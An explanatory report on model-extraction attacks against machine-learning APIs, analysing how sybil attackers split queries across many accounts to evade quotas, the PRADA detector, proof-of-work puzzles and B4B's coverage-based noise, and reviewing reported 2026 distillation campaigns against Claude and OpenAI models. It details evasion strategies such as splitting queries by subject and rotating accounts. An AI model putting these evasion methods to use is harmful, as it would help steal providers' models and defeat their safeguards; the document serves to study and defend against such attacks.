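# Sybil attacks on per-account defences of machine-learning APIs, and defences that transform each account's outputs

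## What is model stealing, and why do defences work account by account?

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the outputs the original returns to its users. Users usually reach the original through a *model API* (application programming interface), a service that keeps the model on the company's servers, runs it on inputs sent over the internet and returns the outputs. Companies that sell such access try to stop customers from collecting enough outputs to train a copy, and many of their defences limit, price or penalise what each account does. In a *sybil attack*, an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts and can stay below every limit while collecting as much as before. One proposed answer is to alter the outputs secretly and differently for each account, so that outputs from different accounts are inconsistent with one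 another.

Customers usually pay for each input they send to the model, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), and need neither special hardware nor much expertise. The provider pays for training in advance and earns the money back through query fees. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) mentions a training cost of over a million dollars for a large version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Someone who gets a decent copy for a fraction of the training cost can stop paying for queries, or sell the same service for less.

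### What a query gives away

A *query* is one input sent to the API, and the output depends on the model. A classifier that receives a photo may return one label ("shoe") or a probability for every label it has. A language model returns text. An *encoder* returns a *representation*, also called an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that places the input in a space where similar inputs lie close together. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but customers feed them into search tools or small models of their own. The encoder described in Google's *Embeddings* documentation turns a text, picture, sound clip or video into 3,072 numbers by default.

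The more an API returns, the easier the model is to steal, and the early attacks show why. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked commercial services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts as victims. Take logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies the d numbers of an input x by d weights w, adds a constant β, and squeezes the result into a probability p. Undo the squeezing and you have

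log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

Each query therefore yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. On Amazon's service, an attack copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

If the service returns only a label instead of probabilities, each answer reveals only which side of a boundary the input fell on. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries, which hinders an attacker but hardly stops one. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) later reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that had compared the two kinds of output found that probabilities gave better copies than labels.

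Large neural networks have far too many parameters to solve for in this way, so the attacker trains a copy instead. They gather inputs, which need not be the provider's training data, send them to the API, and record each input with its output. They then train their own model on these pairs until its outputs resemble the recorded ones.

Researchers commonly score the copy in two ways. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right. *Fidelity* is the share on which the copy and the original give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A perfect copy of a classifier that is right 90% of the time would have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%.

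### Why encoders are easy to copy

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, proposed the defence that combines a limit on each account with a different transformation of each account's outputs. One of the encoders they tested it on, SimSiam, returns 2,048 numbers for every picture, while a classifier with 1,000 possible labels returns a single label. At 32 bits per number, the encoder's output takes 65,536 bits to store and the label about 10 (own calculation). This ratio overstates how much more an attacker learns from the encoder's output, since the 2,048 numbers overlap a good deal in the information they carry, but the attacker does learn more, and in some cases much more.

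Sha, He and colleagues measured this directly in *Can't Steal?*. They took an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and a classifier built on top of it. They stole the encoder through its representations and the classifier through its labels, then checked how often each copy agreed with the original. With CIFAR10 photos as queries, the encoder copy agreed 78.5% of the time and the classifier copy 71.2%. With photos of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%. The classifier has to assign each house number to an unrelated class, so its label gives the attacker almost no information, whereas the representation still shows where the encoder places that picture relative to the others.

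Sha and colleagues also tried a training method that uses those relative positions. It compares the representations of different pictures with one another, whereas the ordinary method matches each one separately. In one test, it raised the copy's accuracy from 45.7% to 71.4%.

Dziedzic and colleagues used 9,000 queries to steal an encoder trained on 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR10 pictures. For each query, they sent a picture to the encoder, ran the same picture through their own model, and adjusted their model to reduce the distance between the two representations. A classifier built on the copy reached 76.9% accuracy, against 79.0% for one built on the original. The encoder returns 512 numbers per picture, so the 9,000 replies contained about 4.6 million numbers to learn from (own calculation).

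Stealing a larger encoder, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, took 200,000 queries. The copy scored 90.5% on a test with pictures of clothing, compared with 91.9% for the original. Clothing is an easy test, however. When Dubiński and colleagues stole an undefended SimSiam with 100,000 queries, their copy also came close to the original on clothing but scored only 68.1% on CIFAR10, compared with the original's 90.4%. So a copy made with roughly this many queries can be useful but still much worse than the original on some tests.

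An encoder gives nearly the same representation to a picture and to a cropped or recoloured version of it. So the attacker can make the budget go further by paying for one reply and reusing it for many altered versions of the picture.

### Distillation, when the output is text

With language models, the usual term is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. A joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), calls the technique legitimate and useful, although it accuses six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Distillation becomes model stealing when the owner of the original model has not agreed to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls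 systematic and unauthorised use of this kind "adversarial distillation".

Language models can be copied in the same way, with prompts as queries and written answers as outputs. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that a model's written-out reasoning is especially good training material, because the copy learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Providers have responded by returning less. Many have restricted access to the probabilities of individual words, and OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full reasoning. The campaigns that made the news in 2026 targeted language models, whereas B4B protects encoders. Whether a similar defence can work for text is a separate question.

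### The honest customer and the attacker

An online shop that wants to sort its product photos might send a few thousand pictures of shoes and coats to an encoder and train a small classifier on the representations. Sorting these photos is the shop's *downstream task*, the job it needs the encoder for. The shop has no use for representations of X-rays or street scenes, so it never requests them.

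An attacker wants to copy the encoder's general behaviour, so that the copy will work for any downstream task, and must therefore query the API for outputs from across the encoder's range. Dubiński and colleagues plotted SimSiam's representations of four image datasets and found that each dataset occupied its own small region. B4B exploits this by tracking each account's *coverage*, the share of the output space that its representations have reached.

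The contrast is one of degree, though. A picture agency that indexes photographs of all kinds of subjects is an honest customer, but its queries could look much like a thief's to the provider. Anyone designing a defence based on this contrast has to decide how broad a range of queries to tolerate.

### Defences during the theft and after it

A provider can defend its model while the attacker is still collecting outputs or after a copy turns up. Defences used after a copy turns up include watermarks and dataset inference. A watermark is a hidden signal that the provider plants in its model or outputs and can look for in a suspect model. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect encoder treats the provider's private training data differently from fresh data, as a stolen copy does but an independently trained encoder does not. Both can help to prove ownership, but only after the attacker has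 the copy.

A defence that acts during the theft can detect suspicious queries, make them slow or expensive, or change the outputs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences for language models. It separates methods that inspect queries from methods that modify responses and scores them differently, because a detector can work perfectly without making the outputs less useful to a thief.

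The simplest change to the outputs is to add random noise to all of them, but this works badly for encoders. Dubiński and colleagues found that a little noise hurt neither honest customers nor attackers, and that a lot of noise hurt both about equally. So a provider that wants to hurt only attackers has to know which queries are theirs.

### Why the account?

A single query is almost no help in detecting model stealing, because a photo of a shoe looks the same whether a shop or a thief sends it. The provider can detect a thief, if at all, from the history of queries, including how many there were, how varied they were and how long they went on. That history has to be recorded under some identifier, and the provider already uses accounts for billing, quotas and logs.

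According to its documentation, OpenAI sets rate limits, such as requests per minute, for each organisation and each project within it, not for each user. Each organisation also has an approved monthly usage limit, and moves to a higher tier, generally with higher rate limits, as its total purchases grow. The provider keeps records on the paying customer, so an "account" in this sense may stand for one hobbyist or a company with a thousand programmers.

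A *per-account defence* is a limit, price or penalty computed from what a single account has done. These defences all assume that each party has only one account. If one party runs several accounts that look independent, each is a *sybil account*, and the provider sees several short, harmless-looking histories instead of one long one.

The word comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman treated for multiple personality disorder. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* adopted it, at Brian Zill's suggestion, to describe the forging of multiple identities in a computer network. The paper showed that such forgery is practically impossible to rule out without a central authority to vouch for identities. Douceur was concerned with networks that store a file on several computers in case one fails or cheats, which gives no protection if the computers are secretly the same machine.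 Someone stealing a model forges identities for a different reason, which is that each new account brings a fresh allowance.

### What the attacker can do

The analysis of sybil attacks on model APIs assumes an attacker with fairly modest powers. They have *black-box* access, meaning they can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, its inner workings or any secret that a defence uses. They can run many accounts and do whatever they like with the outputs on their own computers. Libon and colleagues argue for counting this local work as free because the provider has no control over it. The attacker wants a copy that does well on many downstream tasks and does not need to reproduce the original's parameters exactly.

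Libon and colleagues distinguish an attacker's *query budget*, the number of calls they can make, from their *data budget*, the number of different inputs they have available to send. Extra accounts raise only the query budget. This hardly matters for an image encoder, because pictures are plentiful. Good prompts for a language model take real effort to produce, so the data budget may well be the tighter limit there.

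What makes the accounts dangerous together is that the attacker pools what they return. Write f for the model and suppose the attacker has K accounts, with account k sending the set of queries Q_k. The training set is then

S = all pairs (q, f(q)) with q in Q_1, Q_2, … or Q_K.

S does not depend on which account sent each query. An ordinary API computes the same f for every account, so the attacker collects the same pairs as a single account without limits would.

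## How do per-account limits work, and how does splitting queries defeat them?

Quotas, detectors of unusual query patterns, computing puzzles and B4B's penalty on coverage are all per-account defences. Depending on what an account has already sent, the API may refuse its next query, delay it, charge more for it or return a worse answer. The four defences measure different things, but splitting the queries across several accounts works against all of them.

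### Quotas

A quota restricts only how much an account uses. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three per-minute limits on each organisation, covering requests, input tokens and output tokens (tokens are words or pieces of words). An organisation that exceeds a limit gets an error message and a waiting time. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the allowance refills continuously up to a maximum.

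Call the maximum B and the refill rate r. One account can then send at most B + rt queries in a time t, and an attacker who wants N queries in that time needs

K = N / (B + rt)

accounts, rounded up. For a fixed quota of q queries per account, this is simply N/q. Under a quota of 5,000, the 100,000 queries that Dubiński and colleagues used to steal SimSiam would take 20 accounts. If the quota refills, the attacker can also wait and use fewer accounts.

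A provider cannot make the quota very small, because honest customers have large jobs too. Anthropic's documentation gives 60 requests per minute as an example limit. At that rate, a single account could send 100,000 queries in about 28 hours (own calculation), so someone stealing an encoder might not need to split the queries across accounts. Anthropic starts some new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises them as the organisation builds up a history. This makes a new account less useful to an attacker, who would need ten times as many accounts if each had a tenth of the quota.

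### Detectors of unusual query patterns

A detector examines the content of queries as well as their number. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed an early detector, *PRADA*, that researchers still use for comparison. Attackers at the time often started from a few real pictures and made more by altering them in fixed-size steps, chosen to find where the model's answer changes. PRADA checks the queries for traces of those steps.

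For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the same client sent and the model put in the same class. (To save memory, it compares the new picture with only some of the earlier ones.) An honest client's distances form roughly a bell curve, whereas an attacker's fixed steps produce spikes at a few values. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for how closely numbers follow a bell curve. The test computes

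W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted by size, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from what a true bell curve would give. W lies between 0 and 1, and PRADA raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, of which the first 100 were unaltered pictures. It caught a third attack, which began with 5,000 random inputs, after 5,560 queries. The simulated honest clients set off no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also raised many false alarms when an honest client sent a series of pictures taken while approaching a sign, as a self-driving car would.

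An attacker with one account can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. Splitting the attack across accounts takes no extra queries. PRADA does not run its test on an account with only 100 queries, so 1,000 accounts could send 100 each, or 100,000 in total, without being tested (own calculation). Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients can evade PRADA.

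Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested query splitting in *FlowGuard* with 200 computer-generated queries to a CIFAR10 classifier. PRADA flagged 84% of the queries when one client sent them all, and none when 100 clients sent two each. With so few queries per client, the second result follows from PRADA's design and would be the same for any attack.

Schwarzer and colleagues' own method checks each query separately for whether it looks like ordinary data, so splitting queries across accounts makes no difference to it. It caught 96.5% of the same queries in both settings, but it also flagged 17% of the honest ones. The tests covered only queries that a program had generated from noise, and ordinary photographs sent by an attacker would be much harder for such a check to detect.

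Photographs are a problem for PRADA as well. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent a CIFAR10 classifier photos from CIFAR100, a similar collection with different classes, and the distances looked almost as bell-shaped as an honest client's. Their own detector compares a short window of each account's latest queries, class by class, with the model's training data. If the two differ too much, the API returns random labels. This cut the accuracy of a copy of the CIFAR10 model from 87% to 12%, close to guessing.

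A detector that needs so few queries from each account is harder to evade by splitting queries across accounts. In the CIFAR10 test, the attacker sent 50,000 queries and the window held 16, so keeping every account to one window's worth would take 3,125 accounts (own calculation). Mei and colleagues also expect an attacker to need thousands of accounts, but concede that sybil attacks remain a threat. They suggest shortening the window further to resist sybils, though this would weaken the defence somewhat because honest and malicious accounts are harder to tell apart in a shorter window.

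These tests all used image classifiers and simulated customers. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as an account. In each test week, 50 of the accounts belonged to a simulated campaign that sent about 1,640 queries in total. Each of these accounts sent roughly 33, as many queries as a typical user did that week. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Addresses are only a rough stand-in for accounts, and chat users may behave differently from API customers.

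In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) noted that no existing detector of model stealing combined different users' query histories, so all were vulnerable to sybil attacks. They also warned that a detector with a shared history could leak information about one customer's queries to another.

### Puzzles that cost computing time

A detector that must decide whether an account is malicious will sometimes be wrong about an honest one. If the penalty grows gradually with suspicion, small mistakes do honest customers little harm. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed that customers solve a puzzle before they can read the model's answers, with harder puzzles for more suspicious accounts.

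The puzzle comes from Hashcash, a scheme against denial-of-service attacks that Bitcoin later adapted. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zeros in binary. A hash is a random-looking number of fixed length that a function computes from the string. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution by computing one hash.

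To set the difficulty, the provider first estimates how much each answer gives away:

1. It trains a group of models on separate parts of its data and lets them vote on the query. There were 250 models for handwritten digits and 50 for CIFAR10.
2. If the models agree, the answer reveals little about any particular part of the training data, and the query gets a low cost. If they disagree, the cost is high.
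3. The provider adds the cost to the account's running total and compares this with the total that an honest account would usually have after the same number of queries.
4. The difference, x, sets the time that the puzzle should take, which grows as 1.0075ˣ.

With the number set to 1.0075, an honest customer's queries take less than twice as long in total as they otherwise would. In one test, 10,000 queries to a digit classifier took an honest customer 84 seconds instead of 74. An attacker who sent unrelated ImageNet pictures needed almost six hours.

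But another attacker, who had unlabelled pictures of digits, made 8,000 queries in 67 seconds instead of 59 and produced a copy that was 99.5% accurate. The voting models agree about ordinary digits no matter who sends them, so the defence penalises unfamiliar inputs rather than stealing itself. It deters attackers who cannot get the right kind of data.

Splitting queries across accounts also weakens the penalty for the others. The puzzle time doubles roughly every 93 units of x. An excess of 930 units on one account gives a multiplier of about 1,000. Spread evenly over ten accounts, the same excess gives each a multiplier of about 2, and these add up to about 20 (own calculation).

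Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues reply that a sybil attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. This is true, but the puzzles are much easier than if one account sent all the queries. They also suggest basing each query's puzzle difficulty on that query alone, but leave testing this to future work.

### B4B's penalty on coverage

B4B bases its penalty on how much of the encoder's output space an account's queries cover, which is closer to a direct measure of stealing. That space is far too large to track in detail, so Dubiński and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing to divide it into 4,096 regions, or *buckets*.

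A locality-sensitive hash function tends to put similar inputs in the same bucket, whereas an ordinary one scatters them. Its parameters are a distance T, a factor f greater than 1, and two probabilities, P₁ and P₂, with P₁ much larger than P₂. Two representations at most T apart land in the same bucket with probability at least P₁, and two at least fT apart do so with probability at most P₂.

B4B uses random projections for this. In the common version of the method, the provider picks 12 random directions in the space and records whether a representation points along or against each one. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, and each is a bucket. Similar representations match on most directions, so they often share a bucket.

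For each account, the provider keeps a table with one yes-or-no entry per bucket and marks the bucket of every representation it returns. The coverage E is the fraction of the 4,096 buckets that are marked. The table takes up 512 bytes (own calculation). Comparing all of an account's representations with one another instead would require about five billion comparisons for 100,000 queries.

Coverage depends on the number of buckets. With 256, ImageNet pictures filled every bucket after about 50,000 queries, and even a simple task would fill a large share. With 16,384, ImageNet pictures never filled more than 40%. If there are far too many buckets, nearly every query lands in a new one, so coverage just counts queries. Dubiński and colleagues chose 4,096 as a compromise.

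The penalty is random noise. Before returning a representation, the API adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to it with standard deviation

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1).

At zero coverage, the exponential equals 1 and there is no noise. When E reaches β, the exponential equals α/λ, and σ is almost exactly α. So β is the coverage that the provider considers too high, α is the noise it wants at that point, and λ controls how flat the curve is before then.

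The main experiments used λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8. With these values, the noise grows tenfold for about every 13 percentage points of additional coverage:

| Coverage E | Noise σ (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000005 |
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 40% | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1 |

Dubiński and colleagues chose β by measuring how quickly queries filled the buckets. Ordinary downstream tasks had filled less than 30% of them after 50,000 queries. ImageNet pictures, which stand for an attacker's queries, filled about 80% after roughly 100,000. Dubiński and colleagues call their setting of 0.8 loose and chose it to leave room for honest customers with broader tasks. One such task used a subset of ImageNet with only dogs, in 118 classes, and covered more of the space than CIFAR10 but less than the whole of ImageNet.

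They chose α by looking at how much noise ruins a representation. At a σ of about 0.5, classifiers for their four downstream tasks fell to 10% accuracy, which is the same as guessing among ten classes, so an α of 1 seemed a severe penalty. But in a separate test of constant noise, a CIFAR10 classifier still reached 65% accuracy with a σ of 10. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the amount of noise that makes a representation useless is less certain than the choice of α suggests. The very small λ keeps the noise negligible at low coverage.

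Stricter settings soon reduce honest customers' accuracy. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered β to 0.3, an honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 90.4% to 88.1%. Lowering α to 0.1 as well brought it back to 90.2%. The values also depend on the encoder. DINO, another image encoder, needed an α of 1,000 because its representations contain numbers about a thousand times as large. So a provider has to calibrate the formula for each encoder, based on a guess about what its honest customers will ask for.

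Instead of adding noise, a provider could use the same measure of coverage to set a price, a puzzle, a waiting time or an amount of disk space that the customer must reserve. Noise has the advantage that it also works for free APIs, but it depends on the account's coverage at the moment of the query, so the attacker keeps early replies that are nearly clean. Without running several accounts at once, an attacker could use one until its coverage reached, say, 40%, and then move to the next.

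### Why dividing the activity lowers the penalty

The same piece of arithmetic explains why splitting works against quotas, puzzles and noise. Let C(x) be the penalty for an account with an amount of activity x, whether x stands for queries, excess cost or coverage. Suppose that the penalty rises faster than in proportion, so that C(x)/x, the penalty per unit of activity, grows with x. An account with only a K-th of the activity then pays less per unit:

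C(x/K) / (x/K) < C(x) / x.

Multiply both sides by x, and you have

K × C(x/K) < C(x).

Together, the K accounts receive a smaller total penalty than a single account would for the same activity. If the penalty is x², for example, splitting the activity evenly over ten accounts cuts the total penalty to a tenth. A quota is an extreme case, with no penalty up to the limit and a prohibitive one above it.

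In B4B, one account with a coverage of 80% gets noise with a σ of 1. Now let three accounts cover a third of that each, or about 27%. The exponent, which was ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, falls to 4.6, and the exponential falls from a million to 100. Each account gets

σ = 0.000001 × (100 − 1) ≈ 0.0001.

With two accounts, σ would be about 0.001 (own calculation). The quality of the training data depends on the noise in each reply, so adding up the noise of the three accounts would make little sense. The noise in each reply has fallen by a factor of 10,000.

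Recalibrating α, β and λ does not help much, because the noise depends only on coverage. Whatever their values, an account at 27% coverage gets slightly less noise than an honest customer at 30%, so any setting that ruined the three sybil accounts' replies would also ruin this customer's.

A penalty proportional to coverage would remove the advantage of splitting, at least if it were a charge that adds up across accounts. Three accounts with a third of the coverage each would be charged as much in total as one account with all of it. But an honest customer at 30% coverage would be charged three eighths as much as a thief at 80%. Under B4B's formula, the honest customer gets less than a five-thousandth of the thief's noise (own calculation). Providers want a steep curve because it spares honest customers, but a steeper curve also increases what an attacker gains by splitting.

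The price per query that Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues suggested avoids this problem, because the total is the same however the queries are split among accounts. But the price can depend only on the query itself. It works if the thief's individual queries look different from an honest customer's, as the ImageNet pictures did to the digit classifier. The attacker who sent real digits would pay the same price as an honest customer.

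### Random splits and splits by subject

An attacker who splits queries among three accounts at random will not limit each account to the third of the buckets assumed in the earlier example. If the attacker shuffles 100,000 ImageNet pictures and divides them equally, each account sends about 33,000 pictures of varied subjects, from dogs to trucks. Dubiński and colleagues found that coverage levels off as queries accumulate, so a third of the queries reach much more than a third of the buckets. Even with 50,000 queries, a single account received enough noise to badly damage its copy of the model.

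An attacker can keep each account's coverage low by splitting queries by subject. For example, one account sends only pictures of animals and another only pictures of vehicles. Similar pictures often share buckets, so each account stays in its own part of the space. The attacker doesn't need to know where the buckets are, because sorting pictures by subject works well enough. Dubiński and colleagues added per-account transformations to B4B to counter this kind of attack.

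A simplified calculation gives an idea of the difference. Assume that the 100,000 queries are spread evenly over the 80% of buckets that ImageNet reached, which makes about 30 per bucket, and that no two accounts share a bucket when the attacker splits by subject. The coverage and noise of each account at the end would then be as follows (own calculation):

| Accounts | Queries per account | Random split: coverage | Random split: σ | Split by subject: coverage | Split by subject: σ |
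|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 80% | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 33,333 | 80% | 1 | 27% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 76% | 0.5 | 8% | below 0.00001 |
| 30 | 3,333 | 51% | 0.007 | 3% | below 0.00001 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 21% | 0.00004 | 1% | below 0.00001 |

Real pictures are spread unevenly across buckets, so the accounts in a random split would cover somewhat less of the space than the table shows. The accounts in a split by subject would cover more than it shows, because different subjects share some buckets and a subject as varied as dogs covers a good deal of the space. The gap in coverage between the two splits would therefore be smaller than in the table, but with only a few accounts it should still be large.

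An attacker with many accounts doesn't need to sort the pictures by subject. An account that sends 1,000 queries can fill at most 1,000 of the 4,096 buckets, or 24%, however varied the pictures are, so its noise stays below 0.00007 (own calculation). An attacker with 100 accounts can therefore ignore B4B's coverage penalty, and splitting by subject mainly helps attackers with only a few accounts.

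Splitting queries by subject also makes the accounts harder to recognise. A provider could compare each account's coverage with its number of queries, and accounts from a random split would stand out as unusually varied for their size. An account that sends only pictures of shoes would not stand out in this way, because its history looks like that of a real shoe shop. Any penalty that the provider calculates from this history alone will treat the two accounts the same.

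## What do documented campaigns show about the use of many accounts?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is a prompt and the model's answer.) OpenAI and the US government have since made similar accusations. These reports are the best available evidence that real attackers spread queries over many accounts. But nearly all the numbers come from companies that say they are the victims, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying logs.

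### What the companies and agencies reported

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggests load balancing. The campaigns reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

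The campaigns grew over the year. Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

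Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A reseller's account can therefore serve several companies that are distilling the same model, as well as people not involved in distillation.

OpenAI reported a smaller campaign with far fewer prompts per user. According to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI noticed a little suspicious activity on July 1, and on July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. The prompts were meant to expose the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI describes as the model's internal record of working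 through a task. OpenAI does not know whether all of this activity was related.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, also from September, adds that the accused companies spread their requests over several providers as well as many accounts. They used the model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms that host the same models, and aggregators that pass on requests without the user's details. If one route blocked them, their software switched to another. A model maker that monitored only its own API would have seen a fraction of the traffic.

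Two other accusations are less detailed. A White House memo in April alleged the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported in February that Google had complained of a single campaign that sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests. One account could send that many in little more than a day, so the number of requests alone is not evidence of a sybil attack.

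### How many queries did each account send?

Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how thinly each campaign spread its queries. The last two columns are our own calculations, and many of the counts behind them are minimums or approximations.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Anthropic, February) | not stated | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | unknown |
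| Alibaba (Anthropic, June) | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak (Anthropic, September) | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot (Anthropic, September) | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi (Anthropic, September) | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Zhipu (Anthropic, September) | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Suspicious users (OpenAI, September) | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

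An average of 670 exchanges per account is low for a paying customer. At 60 requests a minute, one account could send them all in about 11 minutes. To force the February campaigns to use ten times as many accounts, Anthropic would have had to cap each account at about 67 exchanges, which a typical user in the ChatGPT logs that Khilar studied would reach in about two weeks (own calculation).

At four prompts per user, no threshold on quantity works. Four queries are too few even for D-ADD's short window, let alone PRADA's test, and B4B would register almost no coverage. A provider has to recognise such prompts by their content or link the accounts that sent them. But the true number of prompts per user may well be higher, because OpenAI's figure of 16,000 counts only prompts that fitted the pattern.

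The February average also hides large differences in exchanges per account. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, or between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges per account if there were 100 to 1,000 accounts (own calculation). Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, rotated through only 273 accounts. For Zhipu, the table counts the exchanges in which the company cleaned up Claude's reasoning for use as training data. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, an average of about 11,000 per account if they all went through those 273 accounts.

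A per-account limit could have hindered some of these campaigns. At Alibaba's peak, each account sent a request about every 100 seconds around the clock. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 (own calculation). Getting that many would have been harder, but one proxy service was already running 20,000 accounts in February. The same limit would also stop a programmer whose coding agent calls the model every few minutes.

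The table also includes only the campaigns that providers detected. An attacker who sends a few varied queries from each account is harder to notice than one who sends thousands of similar ones, so undetected campaigns may well have sent fewer queries per account than those in the table.

### What does access cost on the resale market?

An attacker who needs thousands of accounts can use resellers' accounts instead of creating them. Uren puts resellers' prices at 70% to 90% below the official ones. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) reports that in November, sellers on the messaging service Telegram quoted 6% of Anthropic's official rate for one type of account. At that rate, the official price of one million exchanges buys nearly 17 million (own calculation).

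Mentions of this type of account in the channels that Dekker followed rose from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer. Mentions are not sales, so this is weak evidence of how much access was sold. The prices may also be misleading because, according to Uren, some sellers charge for a leading model and secretly deliver answers from a cheaper one. The real discount is then smaller than it looks, and the buyer is training on the wrong model's answers.

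Uren lists university professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the buyers, along with wholesalers who resell the access. These buyers fund the market whether or not anyone is distilling, so Uren doubts that the US government can do much to disrupt it. Calculations about per-account limits assume that the attacker pays for each extra account, but here the reseller pays and spreads the cost over all its customers.

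Some companies may not need accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

If this is right, the two companies also avoided the limit on their data budget, because their customers wrote the prompts for them. The customers were asking for help with real work, so a detector for artificial prompts would have had little to detect.

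### Who was behind the campaigns?

A provider can cite synchronised traffic or shared payment methods as evidence that one operator controls many accounts. To show that a particular company directed the operator, the provider has to trace the requests back through resellers whose business is to hide where they come from.

Anthropic said in February that it had traced each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

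These details are specific enough that coincidence is unlikely to explain them all. But Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses. It also used the February announcement to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported.

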